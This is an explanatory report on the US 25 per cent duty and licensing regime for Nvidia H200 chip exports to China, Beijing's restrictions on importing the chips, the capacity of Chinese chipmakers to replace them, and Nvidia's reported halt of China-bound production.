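TSMC makes the chip in Taiwan, and Nvidia ships it to the United States. The importer declares that the chip falls within the first band and that no exemption applies, and pays 25 per cent of the chip's customs value. The chip, or a sample from the same shipment, goes to the laboratory. If the test results match the specifications on the licence, Nvidia can export the chip to China, where the customer still needs Beijing's permission to receive it.

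The proclamation gives no prices. Suppose that Nvidia declares a customs value of $30,000, an assumed figure:

$30,000 × 0.25 = $7,500

The customs value may differ from the price the Chinese customer pays. If the declared value reflects an earlier sale in the supply chain, the duty will be less than a quarter of the final price. The table uses an assumed final price of $30,000 throughout. Its last column is based on 75,000 chips, the limit Reuters reported for each customer.

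| Assumed customs value | Duty per chip | Duty as a share of the final price | Duty on 75,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | $2,500 | 8.3% | $187.5 million |
| $20,000 | $5,000 | 16.7% | $375 million |
| $30,000 | $7,500 | 25% | $562.5 million |

Trump described the government's share as "25 percent of the chips in terms of the dollar value". His description matches the proclamation only if the chips' customs value equals their sale price.

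Nvidia has paid the whole tariff itself. In its report for the quarter to 26 July, Nvidia (2026) wrote that it had been "unable to pass along any of the tariff" to customers and did not expect to do so in future. It counts tariffs as a product cost, so they reduce its gross margin. On a $30,000 chip that costs $7,500 to make, a $7,500 duty would cut the margin from 75 per cent, Nvidia's company-wide average that quarter, to 50 per cent.

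Hopper shipments to China made up less than 1 per cent of Nvidia's $89.0 billion data-centre revenue in the quarter, so the 25 per cent duty on those chips was probably below $223 million.

### The case for the duty

The government's authority to impose Section 232 tariffs is fairly secure in general. The Supreme Court held in 1976 that the president may charge importers under the section. In *Learning Resources v. Trump*, on 20 February 2026, the court ruled that a different law, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, does not authorise tariffs, and contrasted it with Section 232, which does.

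The White House argues that the tariff encourages companies to make chips in the United States and reduces dependence on foreign suppliers. The proclamation treats imports of AI chips as a threat when they do not help to build up the US technology supply chain. On this reasoning, it taxes chips that pass through the country on their way to China and spares those that stay in US data centres.

The Constitution's Export Clause bars any "Tax or Duty" on goods exported from a US state. Defenders can answer that Nvidia owes the duty when a chip arrives in the United States, before any export. Nvidia would owe nothing on H200s it made in the United States and exported to China, while some chips imported for domestic use might be taxable. The Supreme Court has also allowed general taxes that fall on exporters along with others, such as a tax on corporate income.

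They can make a similar argument about the ban on licence fees, because Customs collects the duty under one statute and BIS issues licences under another. The ban covers fees charged "in connection with" licence applications, and the Congressional Research Service found no court decision interpreting it.

### Critics' objections

Vivian Dong, a lawyer at the advocacy group Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology, makes the fullest case against the duty in *Trump's Illegal AI Chip Export Controls, and Who Can Challenge Them* (2026). Dong argues that the government has moved the point of collection from the licensing office to customs, but companies still pay in order to export, whatever the charge is called. Dong cites Trump's statement that he wanted Huang to "pay us as a country something" in the H20 deal as evidence that the aim was revenue. Only Congress can impose taxes, so on this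 argument the charge also needs a clear grant of power from Congress.

Section 232 may not authorize this tariff. It allows the president to adjust imports, and tariffs are usually meant to reduce them. Here the government required companies to import chips that would otherwise have gone elsewhere, then taxed the imports. The Congressional Research Service wrote that this might amount to "adjusting imports to impose tariffs". The stated threat is also a poor justification, because a chip that spends a short time in a US laboratory does not make the country more dependent on Taiwan.

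The detour also weakens the government's position on the Export Clause. The government could argue that H20s, which went to China from Asia, were never exported from a US state, but H200s do leave from US soil. The Supreme Court has struck down taxes on the process of exporting as well as on the goods, including taxes on shipping documents and on insurance for export cargoes. It also rejected a tax on baseballs and bats that a manufacturer had agreed to ship to a buyer in Venezuela, a case described in the Heritage Foundation's *Essay No. 72*.

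The government may charge exporters a "user fee" for a service, but the fee has to match the service fairly closely. A duty based on the chip's value doesn't meet that test, because it is three times as high on a $30,000 chip as on a $10,000 one, even though BIS has no more work to do.

The critics describe more accurately how the charge works in practice. Defenders rely heavily on hypothetical cases, such as an H200 made in the United States or a domestic buyer who fits no exemption. It is less certain that the critics would win in court. Courts have traditionally given presidents some latitude on tariffs, although a 2024 Supreme Court decision, *Loper Bright*, may have reduced it.

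### Who could challenge it

Nvidia has the clearest injury because it pays the duty, but it has little reason to sue. If Nvidia won, the government could refuse the licences. The Cato Institute called the H20 deal "likely unconstitutional" but likewise doubted that a challenge would come soon.

Dong suggests many other plaintiffs, including rival chipmakers, cloud companies, AI developers that compete with Chinese firms, and US customers whose orders might be late. Their difficulty is that the harm to them comes from the licences rather than the duty. A court could strike down the duty and leave the licences in place, which would make exports to China cheaper. Dong argues that the government granted the licences because of the payments, so striking down the duty would end the licences too, but a court would have to accept that link.

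Chinese buyers could in theory sue as customers of a taxed supplier, but Nvidia's statement that it passed none of the tariff on to them undermines that claim. The same statement would help US states sue, because some, such as California, tax a share of Nvidia's net income, which falls when Nvidia absorbs the duty.

In March 2026, the Congressional Research Service listed only one lawsuit over the arrangement. Two Nvidia shareholders had sued the company in a Delaware state court in January, arguing that the law forbids payments for export licences. They asked for access to company records but did not ask the court to cancel the arrangement.

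In Congress, Sydney Kamlager-Dove introduced a bill in November 2025, before the H200 announcement, that would ban fees and revenue-sharing tied to export licences and require any money already collected to be returned within 30 days, according to congress.wiki's *BIS License Fee Prohibition Act* (2025). Another bill, H.R. 6875, would generally require Congress to approve licences to export certain chips to China.

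### The tariff since January

The tariff was still in its original form in late August 2026. The commerce secretary was due to update Trump by 1 July on the market for data-centre chips, to help him decide whether to change the tariff. Stan (2026) reported on 27 August, in *What the US semiconductor tariff does and does not currently touch*, that the Commerce Department had not published the update and that the exemption for data centres was under review. According to Law360's *Lutnick Says Semiconductor Tariffs Coming, With Carveouts*, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick has said that a broad semiconductor tariff is planned, with exemptions for companies that commit to manufacturing in the United States.

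An industry study that Stan cites estimated that taxing US data centres would cost $90 billion a year and eliminate 243,000 jobs. For an effect on that scale, Trump would have to both end the exemption and widen the present bands, which do not cover the B200. US companies would then pay the duty on a large scale, and the government could more easily defend it in court as a tax on imports.

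## How Beijing controlled the buyers

A US licence allowed Nvidia to export H200s, but the Chinese government decided separately whether buyers could bring them into mainland China. It had already used this power in 2025 to keep out the H20 after Washington had agreed to the sales. By mid-May 2026 the US had cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy the H200, but Nvidia had not delivered any, according to Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200*.

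The US published its conditions in a regulation, but almost everything known about the Chinese conditions comes from unnamed people who spoke to reporters. The reports cite no published order, quota or list of criteria. The exact terms are uncertain, and some accounts conflict.

### Which bodies acted

| Body | Reported role | Who told reporters |
|---|---|---|
| Customs authorities | Told customs agents in January that H200s could not enter China | Three unnamed people |
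| Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, and Ministry of Commerce | Approved purchases by four named companies in late January | Two unnamed people |
| National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the state planning body | Drew up the conditions for those approvals | One unnamed person |
| NDRC | Decided on each purchase separately by August | Unnamed people and press reports |
| Officials of unspecified bodies | Told companies to buy only when necessary, and later to justify each request | Several unnamed people |

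It is unclear which body made the final decision. In January the two ministries gave the approvals and the NDRC set the terms, but by August reports described the NDRC as approving purchases. The NDRC may have taken over the decision, or the January accounts may have understated its role.

The government's guidance discouraged companies from ordering chips, and its customs instruction stopped any that arrived anyway. Because the government had published nothing, it could change its terms without repealing a rule.

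### The January restrictions and the first approvals

On 13 January, the day BIS announced its new licensing policy, Chinese officials called technology companies to meetings and told them not to buy H200s unless necessary. That week, customs authorities told agents that the chip was not permitted to enter the country. *China's customs agents told Nvidia's H200 chips are not permitted sources say*, a Reuters report carried by The Standard, quotes one person who said the wording was so severe that it was "basically a ban for now".

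The officials gave no reasons and did not say whether the measure was temporary. Reuters could not establish whether it applied to existing orders. The Information reported that the government would approve purchases in special circumstances, such as research in partnership with universities.

Two weeks later the government gave its first approvals. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent received permission to buy more than 400,000 H200s in total, according to four people cited in The Standard's *China gives nod to ByteDance Alibaba and Tencent to buy Nvidia's H200*. One of them said the approvals came during Huang's visit to China that week. Other companies joined a queue. Two days later, Reuters' *China conditionally approves DeepSeek to buy Nvidia's H200 chips* reported that the AI start-up DeepSeek had also received conditional approval.

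All these approvals came with conditions that officials were still writing. One proposal, which Reuters had reported earlier, would have required companies to buy a set ratio of Chinese chips with each H200 purchase. One source told Reuters that the terms were too restrictive and that customers were not yet turning their approvals into orders. Huang said in Taipei on 29 January that Nvidia had received no word of the approvals and that he believed China was still finalising the licence.

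The reported total averages about 133,000 chips for each of the three companies, more than either ceiling later reported for a single customer under the US licences (75,000 and 100,000). If Beijing had let in everything it reportedly approved in January, the US limit would probably have been tighter than Beijing's.

### The approvals reported in March

In early March, Beijing's position was that companies could buy the H200 but should consider local chips first, according to Asia Times. Nvidia had said in late February that it did not know whether China would allow any imports.

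On 17 March Freifeld, Cherney and Mo reported for Reuters that Nvidia had won Beijing's approval, citing a single source who said the company now had Chinese licences for many customers. Huang told CNBC the same day that Nvidia had clearance from both governments. But the Chinese embassy in Washington said it was "not aware of the specifics", and a source at a Chinese company did not know whether the government had given final approval. Nvidia had told that company only that it could now place orders.

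Later statements make a full approval in March unlikely. Asia Business Daily's *US Commerce Secretary* reports that on 23 April Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, said the Chinese had "not purchased anything". In May Nvidia's chief financial officer, Colette Kress, said the H200 had not yet brought in any revenue from China and added, "We are uncertain whether any imports will be allowed into the country." Nvidia had used similar words in February.

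The simplest explanation is that Beijing had let some companies order the chips without agreeing to let the shipments across the border. Alternatively, the approvals may have been genuine but, as in January, came with terms that buyers would not accept.

### July: limited purchases for training

On 8 July The Information reported that Chinese officials had told Alibaba, ByteDance, DeepSeek and others that they would be able to buy limited numbers of H200s. Each company had to say how many it needed and why, according to The Straits Times' *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (2026). Feng's *Game-changer?* (2026) cites a separate source for the plan to allow limited purchases and adds that companies would have to explain why a Chinese chip would not do.

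The H200s were for training models, and Beijing wanted companies to give priority to Chinese processors for inference. This division makes technical sense because the H200's lead over the H20 is much larger in training than in the decode stage of inference. A Chinese chip with the H20's computing power and fast enough memory would therefore be at a much smaller disadvantage in inference than in training.

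The total might be less than 200,000 chips, although the government was still working out the number. That would be less than half of what Reuters had reported in January for three companies alone, and roughly the size of the Hopper fleet that one US company, xAI, had in June 2025. The January and July figures come from different unnamed people, so they do not prove that Beijing reduced a quota, but the lower figure and the conditions suggest that its policy was more cautious than in January.

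### August: keeping the chips outside the mainland

The first substantial deliveries followed in the summer. On 18 August the *Financial Times* reported that ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 H200s in recent weeks and that a few other companies could soon get similar numbers. Nvidia's partners, including Lenovo, had told Chinese customers the week before that they could order H200 products again. Every purchase still needed the NDRC's approval, according to the Tom's Hardware article *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*.

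Beijing wanted most of the H200s that the companies were licensed to buy to stay outside the mainland. Reuters' *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026), which summarises the *Financial Times* article, puts each company's US allowance at up to 100,000 chips, though the licence records released in November fit 75,000 better. By these figures, a company with 10,000 chips on the mainland had brought in 10 to 13 per cent of its allowance.

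Permission to buy was separate from permission to import, so a company could own tens of thousands of H200s with both governments' consent and still be unable to install them in its data centres in Beijing or Shanghai.

Regulators told the companies they could send the chips to Hong Kong, which has its own customs border with the mainland. Hong Kong also made sense under US rules. The US government treats it as part of China for export controls, so an H200 for a data centre there could qualify for case-by-case review, unlike one for a Chinese company's data centre in another country.

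But Hong Kong had too few data centres for the chips, and there were worries about the electricity supply, according to *中國傳准輝達H200晶片進口 字節騰訊各獲1萬枚*, an article in the Hong Kong Economic Journal (信報財經新聞). An H200 draws up to 700 watts, so 100,000 of them would need up to 70 megawatts, not counting cooling and the rest of the servers. The newspaper's sources hoped that Beijing would gradually relax the restriction.

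Under the restriction, companies' mainland engineers could still use H200s in Hong Kong over a network. The *Financial Times* reported that the restriction was meant to support domestic chipmakers. It would probably help them because a company building a new data centre on the mainland would have to fill most of it with Chinese chips.

By 6 November Beijing had still not approved large-scale imports. Three people told Reuters that small quantities had also reached the mainland through intermediaries and indirect routes, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). The industry ministry and the NDRC did not respond to questions. Eleven days later Nvidia said it had stopped shipping the chips to China.

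### Why Beijing held back

Protecting Chinese chipmakers is the best-supported motive. Reporters cited it in January, March, July, August and November, and it fits the details of the policy well. A company that must justify not buying a Chinese chip, or run its inference on Chinese processors, becomes a customer for Huawei or Cambricon, two of the main domestic suppliers. Unrestricted H200 sales would have taken many of those orders away, because the H200 was better and the companies' engineers already knew Nvidia's software.

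Beijing also had reason to fear another US cut-off. Reuters reports that it was reluctant to rely more on US technology. Since 2022 the US had blocked sales of one Nvidia chip after another, most recently the H20. A Chinese company that built its next models around the H200 would depend on a licence that a US official could withdraw. In December 2025 the Fudan Development Institute, a research body at Fudan University in Shanghai, argued that Trump had approved the H200 mainly to preserve Nvidia's dominance. It did not regard the approval as an easing of the technological blockade.

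A third concern was hardware security. The Straits Times reports that Beijing has cited fears that US-made chips could pose a cybersecurity risk, but does not specify what officials thought the chips might do. This concern explains the policy less well than the first two. If officials had believed that the H200 itself was dangerous, they would probably not have let the country's leading AI developers train their models on it. Moving most of the chips to Hong Kong would not have removed the risk either, since the same companies would still have sent their data to the chips.

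The restrictions may also have served as a bargaining tool. In January, Reuters could not tell whether Beijing meant to use them in talks with Washington, and Semafor's *China approves first batch of Nvidia H200 chip imports* (2026) described the first approvals as a sign of warmer relations before Trump's planned April visit. However, the limits on large imports stayed in place as relations changed several times, so bargaining probably affected the timing more than the underlying policy.

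Some Chinese commentators linked the January restrictions to the US interception, on 20 December 2025, of a tanker carrying Venezuelan oil to China. According to Asia Times, Jin Canrong, a professor at Renmin University, said on 19 December that the H200 approval was a good opportunity for China. Six days later he said that China might not need the chip. But Beijing had been blocking the H20 since about August, four months before the interception, and the commentators offered no evidence that officials had linked the two events.

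### The demand from Chinese AI companies

The companies wanted far more chips than Beijing would let in. In December 2025, Reuters' sources said Chinese technology companies had ordered more than two million H200s at around $27,000 each. Nvidia then had 700,000 in stock. The orders would have been worth about $54 billion, but they overstate firm demand somewhat because buyers who expect a shortage tend to order more than they need.

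By the end of October 2026, sellers on the mainland were asking more than 6 million yuan for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year earlier, according to one person who spoke to Reuters. The increase suggests that many buyers disagreed with a March headline in the state-run *Global Times*, which cited an analyst's view that Nvidia's chips had gone from "essential" to "optional". The risk of dealing in chips without authorisation may explain part of the rise.

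ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent also ordered more than three million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, a weaker product that complies with US export limits. Reuters put the orders' list price at over $35 billion, or a little under $12,000 a card. Companies that could not get enough H200s were evidently willing to spend heavily on weaker Nvidia hardware, although Beijing may not let the cards in.

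Switching to Chinese chips takes work as well as money. Most Chinese developers have built their large models on Nvidia's architecture and must adapt them to run on Huawei's, according to the AI-generated digest that accompanies Caixin's *Nvidia Restarts Production of H200 Chips for China, Jensen Huang Says* (2026). The large cloud companies still preferred Nvidia, while government-led computing centres, which have more reason to follow official policy, were adopting domestic chips.

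Analysts told Feng that Beijing's July decision was a "middle-ground solution" that would relieve the shortage of chips for training the most advanced models while Chinese manufacturers improved their own products. Shi Shenchang, a Shanghai lawyer who works on export controls, gave a similar explanation, saying that domestic chips were unlikely to fill the gap in computing power in the near term.

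This compromise still left the AI companies at a large disadvantage. Two hundred thousand H200s spread over several developers would give each a useful training cluster, but a small one by current US standards. A single data centre can now use more than 400,000 of the faster Blackwell chips.

### How far Chinese chips could replace the H200

Beijing's policy depended on Chinese chipmakers being able to replace the foreign chips it kept out. There is reasonable evidence on how well their chips perform, but much less on how many they make.

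In January Reuters reported that Huawei and other Chinese companies had products that rivaled the H20 but lagged far behind the H200. Caixin's digest likewise puts most domestic chips level with the H20. Neither comparison names a test or a workload, and the digest contains at least one error, dating the H20's release to 2026. But in November Reuters still said the H200 had capabilities that Chinese alternatives had yet to match.

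Huawei could narrow the gap with its planned Ascend chips, the 950PR in early 2026, the 960 in 2027 and the 970 in 2028. These are the company's own target dates, and they don't show how many chips it will be able to produce.

Memory is a particular difficulty for Chinese chipmakers. Nvidia gets its high-bandwidth memory largely from South Korea's SK Hynix, but in December 2024 the Biden administration blocked South Korean exports of this memory to China. Huawei said in September 2025 that it had developed two types of its own. Asia Times says it is unclear how Huawei and its supplier, ChangXin Memory Technologies, could have advanced so quickly. It also reports that South Korean prosecutors indicted ten people in December 2025 on suspicion of leaking Samsung's memory technology to ChangXin. A shortage of fast memory would hurt inference most, and Beijing wanted to reserve that work for Chinese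 chips.

Cambricon has reported the firmest sales figure. Its revenue rose 453 per cent in 2025, from a small base, to 6.5 billion yuan ($944 million). It also made its first annual profit excluding one-off items, of 1.8 billion yuan. Nvidia's sales of H20s alone in the quarter that ended in April 2025 were almost five times Cambricon's revenue for the whole year.

Cambricon's revenue also allows a rough guess at volume. If all of it came from chips sold at the H20's price of around $12,000, the company sold about 79,000:

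$944 million ÷ $12,000 ≈ 79,000 chips

The number would be higher if the chips were cheaper, and lower if some of the revenue came from other products. By comparison, SemiAnalysis estimated that Nvidia made a million H20s in 2024. Cambricon could therefore have replaced only a small part of Nvidia's former sales. Most of the rest would have had to come from Huawei, which leads the domestic industry, but Huawei's output can't be estimated from Cambricon's accounts.

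Nvidia's market share in China is even harder to measure. Huang told investors that it had fallen from 95 per cent to zero. That figure covers only Nvidia's authorised sales of AI chips, not smuggled chips or those that Chinese companies rent abroad. It also doesn't measure the chips already installed in Chinese data centres, where H20s and older Nvidia models would have remained in use.

Chinese companies did not necessarily supply everything Nvidia once did, even if Nvidia's share fell to zero. They could have had nearly all the authorised sales in a market that was short of chips. The headline of James's August article has homemade chips cornering the Chinese market, but regulators were keeping out their strongest competitor at the time. The high price of H200 servers two months later suggests that domestic production had not met demand, at least for training.

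### What Chinese officials said in public

Chinese officials said very little about the H200 and did not publicly acknowledge that their government was restricting it. On 9 December 2025, the day after Trump's announcement, a reporter asked the foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun whether China would allow purchases. Guo replied that China advocated "mutual benefit" through cooperation, according to the Chinese financial news service 智通財經 (2025). When reporters asked about the first approvals on 29 January, Guo referred them to the relevant authorities, according to Wallstreetcn's *China has approved the import of the first batch of NVIDIA H200* (2026). Those authorities had not answered Reuters' questions.

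After the July reports, Liu Chang, a spokesman for the Chinese embassy in Washington, said China's position on US chip exports was consistent and that the country opposed the "weaponisation" of technological and economic issues. Liu neither confirmed nor denied that Beijing was about to allow some H200s into the country.

Officials were much more direct about US restrictions. On 12 November a reporter asked about claims that Northwestern Polytechnical University had acquired several H200s despite US controls. The foreign ministry's Mao Ning was not aware of the case, but objected to "discriminatory lists" and the suppression of Chinese institutions, according to Global Times' *China opposes US overstretching national security concept, unjustified suppression of Chinese institutions* (2026).

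Four days later the US Commerce Department issued its interim rule on remote access. The rule also requires licences to ship advanced chips to companies in Singapore, Thailand, Malaysia, Indonesia and Brazil, because the chips might end up in China. Guo called it "typical economic coercion", according to *US chip export restrictions 'typical economic coercion'* (蔺, 2026). *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (Global Times, 2026) reports that China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if Washington persisted.

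The new rule threatened Chinese companies' use of Nvidia chips in other countries, which Beijing had largely tolerated. Beijing responded more mildly to the loss of the H200. On 18 November an Agence France-Presse reporter asked Guo about Nvidia's decision to stop shipping the chip to China. Guo said only that China had already explained its position on US chip exports many times, according to Yicai's *英伟达停止向中国供应H200芯片，外交部回应* (2026).

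## The halt reported on 5 March

In early March 2026 Nvidia had US permission to sell a few H200s in China but no assurance that Beijing would let them in. On 5 March the *Financial Times* reported that Nvidia had stopped making H200s for the Chinese market and had moved the TSMC capacity to Vera Rubin.

The newspaper cited two people with knowledge of the matter. Shivani Tanna of Reuters summarised the article the same day and wrote that the agency could not immediately verify it. Neither Nvidia nor TSMC immediately responded to Reuters' questions. Huang's remark twelve days later about "restarting our manufacturing", reported in Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia CEO Says Company Firing Up H200 Production for China* (2026), is better evidence because it implies that production had stopped.

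One of the newspaper's sources explained that "instead of waiting in a limbo, Nvidia has to move on" to what it could achieve with certainty, especially while its advanced products were in short supply. The source added that the change might speed up delivery of Vera Rubin. Zuhair quotes the source at length in *China's Catch-22 Is Pushing NVIDIA to the Brink*. All About Industries also carries the quotation, but wrongly says that Nvidia developed the H200 specially for China, which was true of the H20.

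US companies also bought the H200, so "production for China" was a share of Nvidia's manufacturing plan for the chip. Nvidia could have dropped that share and kept making H200s for other customers, but it is unclear whether it did.

The halt came about a week after Nvidia disclosed its first US licence for the H200, which covered only "small amounts". According to The Deep Dive's *Nvidia Halts China-Bound H200 Production, Pivots TSMC Capacity to Next-Gen Vera Rubin*, Bloomberg reported on 2 March that the Trump administration was considering a limit of 75,000 H200s for each Chinese customer. Tanna took the halt as a sign that Nvidia did not expect meaningful sales in China in the near term.

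### How much production there was to stop

Nvidia was making only "very limited quantities" of the H200 when Trump approved the exports in December 2025, because it was concentrating on Blackwell and Rubin, according to a Reuters report carried by LexisNexis. Chinese customers were worried about supply and asked Nvidia about it.

Chinese orders exceeded two million chips by the end of the month. Nvidia had 700,000 in stock, so it still had about 1.3 million to make and asked TSMC to increase production. The Standard's *Nvidia requires full upfront payment for H200 chips in China sources say*, a Reuters report from January, says the extra production would begin in the second quarter of 2026. SiliconANGLE (2025), summarising an earlier Reuters report, says the second half of that year. The Standard's date is probably right because it carries Reuters' own text.

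In early January, Huang said that Nvidia had "fired up our supply chain". The following week, Chinese customs told agents that H200s could not enter the country. The *Financial Times* then reported that suppliers of H200 parts had paused production, according to LexisNexis' *Nvidia H200 chip parts suppliers halt output after China blocks shipments*. The suppliers had been working around the clock to prepare for shipments as early as March, and Nvidia had expected more than a million orders from China.

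Part of the supply chain had therefore stopped seven weeks before the March report. If the extra production at TSMC was not due to start until April, much of what Nvidia gave up in March was probably capacity it had reserved for later. Nvidia may also have stopped the small amount of production already under way.

### From wafer order to finished chip

Nvidia owns no chip factories. To get more H200s it has to order from several companies, some of them many months ahead.

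Production begins with an order to TSMC for wafers, silicon discs 300 millimetres across on which it makes many dies at once. Each H200 die covers about 814 square millimetres, so about 63 fit on a wafer. The 1.3 million chips that Nvidia still had to make would have taken at least 20,600 wafers, and more because some dies fail. TSMC builds up the circuits layer by layer, which typically takes around three months.

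Meanwhile, Nvidia has to secure the memory. Each H200 needs six stacks of a type called HBM3e. Nvidia buys memory from SK Hynix, Micron and Samsung, according to its annual report for the year to 25 January (Nvidia, 2026).

TSMC joins the H200's die and memory using an advanced packaging technology called CoWoS, short for "chip on wafer on substrate". It places the die and the six memory stacks side by side on an interposer, a thin slice of silicon that carries thousands of fine connections between them. It then mounts the assembly on a base that connects to a circuit board. If memory runs short, finished dies can't be packaged until more arrives.

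Each die is tested before packaging, because a faulty one would waste six good memory stacks, and the packaged chip is tested again afterwards. Contract manufacturers such as Hon Hai and Wistron then assemble the finished products. An H200 for China must also go through the United States for the laboratory test.

Nvidia has had lead times of more than twelve months for some products, so it orders before it knows what customers will buy. It cannot cancel some of those orders.

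Stopping production also involves several companies. According to APH Networks' *Nvidia responds to reports that its H20 GPU for China is ending*, The Information reported in 2025 that Nvidia was winding down the H20 and had sent instructions to Amkor, which packaged the chip, and to Samsung. The H200's parts suppliers evidently paused well before Nvidia gave up its capacity at TSMC. Dies already in the factory can still be packaged after Nvidia stops ordering new wafers, so the supply of finished chips may not fall for months.

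### What TSMC could transfer to Vera Rubin

TSMC can't make the H200 and Vera Rubin on the same production line, although the reports of a transfer from one to the other suggest that it can. It makes the H200's die on a 4-nanometre process and Rubin's on a newer 3-nanometre process, which needs different equipment settings, different masks (the templates for printing the circuits) and largely different production lines. Each Rubin processor also uses two dies close to the maximum size the machines can print, while the H200 uses one.

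The memory differs as well. Asia Times reports that Hopper chips use HBM3 and HBM3e, that Blackwell uses HBM3e, and that Rubin was expected to use the next generation, HBM4.

| Resource | H200 | Rubin | Could Nvidia reuse it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wafers | 4-nanometre process | 3-nanometre process | Not directly |
| Memory | HBM3e | HBM4 | Not the finished stacks; the same suppliers could change what they make |
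| Advanced packaging | CoWoS with a single silicon interposer | CoWoS with small silicon bridges | Partly, once TSMC has adapted the equipment |
| Testing and assembly | Mostly servers of eight chips | Mostly complete racks | Some staff, space and equipment |
| Nvidia's spending and supply agreements | Shared | Shared | Yes, where the contracts allow |

Packaging is the most plausible place for a physical transfer. The two versions of CoWoS share many steps, and packaging has limited Nvidia before. In 2024 TrendForce reported that capacity was tight for CoWoS-L, the version with silicon bridges, and that Nvidia would reserve its best Blackwell chips for large cloud companies, according to TechPowerUp's *News Posts matching #Hopper*.

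Some of the capacity that the *Financial Times* described as going to Vera Rubin may have gone to Blackwell instead, although the newspaper's sources did not mention this. Blackwell would have been the natural user for the H200's wafers, because TSMC makes it on a related 4-nanometre process. It could also have used HBM3e that Nvidia had bought for the H200, if the stacks met its specifications. Nvidia was still selling every Blackwell it could make.

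"Reallocating capacity" can also describe a commercial decision. Nvidia competes with Google and others for TSMC's most advanced production, and every order takes up some of Nvidia's budget and TSMC's engineering time. If Nvidia told TSMC that it wanted fewer H200s and more Rubins, both companies could reasonably call this a reallocation even if no machine switched from making one chip to making the other.

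The timing fits Rubin's schedule. Colette Kress, Nvidia's chief financial officer, said in Nvidia's *Q4 2026 Earnings Call* (2026) that the company had shipped the first Vera Rubin samples to customers in the last week of February and planned to start production shipments in the second half of the year. For chips to ship in July or August, TSMC would have had to start wafers in the spring, because processing takes three months and is followed by packaging and testing. A large H200 order starting in April would have needed packaging at about the same time as the Rubin chips.

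In its export applications, Nvidia also had to certify that H200s for China would not take foundry capacity from US users of similar or better chips. That would have been easier for chips it had already made.

### The 250,000 chips in stock

Many accounts of the halt mention a stockpile of about 250,000 H200s. TrendForce's *NVIDIA Reportedly Halts H200 Production on China Uncertainty* (2026) takes the figure from the Chinese outlet Wallstreetcn, which attributes it to the *Financial Times*.

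TrendForce wrote that Nvidia "has produced around 250,000 H200 chips so far". This most likely means chips made for China. The total for all customers must be higher, since xAI alone had 50,000 H200s in June 2025 and many other US companies had bought the chip since 2024. Wallstreetcn treats the 250,000 chips as available stock and adds that they would be enough if the two governments approved only limited orders.

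Other published figures are very different:

| Figure | Date | What it counts | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 80,000 | January 2026 | H200s in existing stock | Tom's Hardware, which names no source |
| 700,000 | December 2025 | H200s and Grace Hopper chips in stock | Reuters' unnamed sources |
| 250,000 | March 2026 | H200s "produced" | *Financial Times*, through Wallstreetcn and TrendForce |

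Grace Hopper combines a Hopper GPU with one of Nvidia's general-purpose processors. SiliconANGLE includes it in the 700,000, but The Standard and The Deep Dive describe all 700,000 as H200s.

The figures of 700,000 and 250,000 chips probably count different things. Deliveries to China cannot explain the difference, because Nvidia had not made any. It could have sold 450,000 chips elsewhere, but at the Chinese price of $27,000 each those sales would have been worth about $12 billion, and Nvidia attributed its growth that winter mainly to Blackwell.

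Nvidia's accounts are consistent with either number. It held $21.4 billion of inventory on 25 January, according to Nvidia's *CFO Commentary on Fourth Quarter and Fiscal 2026 Results*. If an H200 cost a quarter of its selling price to make, in line with the company's average gross margin of 75 per cent, each chip would be on the books at about $6,750:

250,000 × $6,750 = $1.7 billion, or 8 per cent of inventory

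700,000 × $6,750 = $4.7 billion, or 22 per cent of inventory

Even with the lower of these amounts, Nvidia could have kept selling for some time after it stopped production. At the proposed limit of 75,000 chips per customer, 250,000 chips would fully supply three Chinese companies. Nvidia had always planned to fill its first Chinese orders from stock and deliver them before the Lunar New Year in mid-February.

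The stock also made the decision easier to reverse. Wallstreetcn reported that Nvidia had not ruled out making more H200s and could reassign or expand capacity within about three months, filling orders from inventory in the meantime. If the three months covers only the reassignment, new chips would take about another three months to make. With 250,000 chips in stock, the extra delay might not matter, but Nvidia could not have supplied two million chips this way.

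### What Nvidia told investors in February

Nvidia published its results on 25 February, eight days before the *Financial Times* report. Revenue for the quarter was $68.1 billion, including $62.3 billion from the data-centre business. Kress told investors that the H200 had earned nothing in China and that Nvidia did not know whether any imports would be allowed. Kress's prepared remarks did not mention H200 production.

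Nvidia forecast revenue of $78 billion for the next quarter, plus or minus 2 per cent, and assumed no data-centre computing revenue from China. The 2 per cent margin is $1.56 billion, equal to the revenue from about 58,000 H200s at $27,000 each. "Small amounts" of sales to China would have made little difference to the forecast, and Nvidia did not have to change it when it stopped production.

Nvidia wrote more bluntly in its annual report that, at the end of January, it was "effectively foreclosed" from competing in China's data-centre computing market. It said that under the rules at the time it could not deliver a competitive product there that both governments would approve. It argued that its absence was helping competitors build customer and developer bases that they could later use to challenge it worldwide. Kress also said on the call that Chinese rivals, strengthened by recent stock-market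 listings, were making progress.

Nvidia was lobbying for looser export rules, so it has an interest in this argument. But the description of the H200 programme is harder to dismiss as lobbying, because a company that expected large sales within months would have had strong reason to tell its shareholders.

US licences had already brought Nvidia little revenue from the H20. The exports that Washington licensed in August 2025 earned the company only about $60 million, compared with $4.6 billion from the chip in one quarter earlier that year.

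### The financial choice

If Nvidia kept making H200s for China, it risked repeating the H20 write-down. Accounting rules require a company to value its inventory at cost or at the amount it can sell for, whichever is lower. Nvidia also has to book a charge when it has committed to buy more parts than it expects to need. It recorded $7.2 billion of such charges in the year to January 2026, including the $4.5 billion for the H20.

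If a company later sells chips it has written down, the earlier charge comes back as extra profit. Nvidia recovered $1.5 billion in the same year through such sales or by settling its commitments to suppliers. There was also demand for the H200 outside China. Kress said that even Hopper chips were "sold out in the cloud", meaning that cloud companies had rented out all they had. Demand for computing power was therefore strong, but those companies would not necessarily buy hundreds of thousands more H200s when newer chips were available. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia fires back at rumors it will require upfront payment from clients* predicted that Nvidia would find it very hard to sell that many if Beijing refused them.

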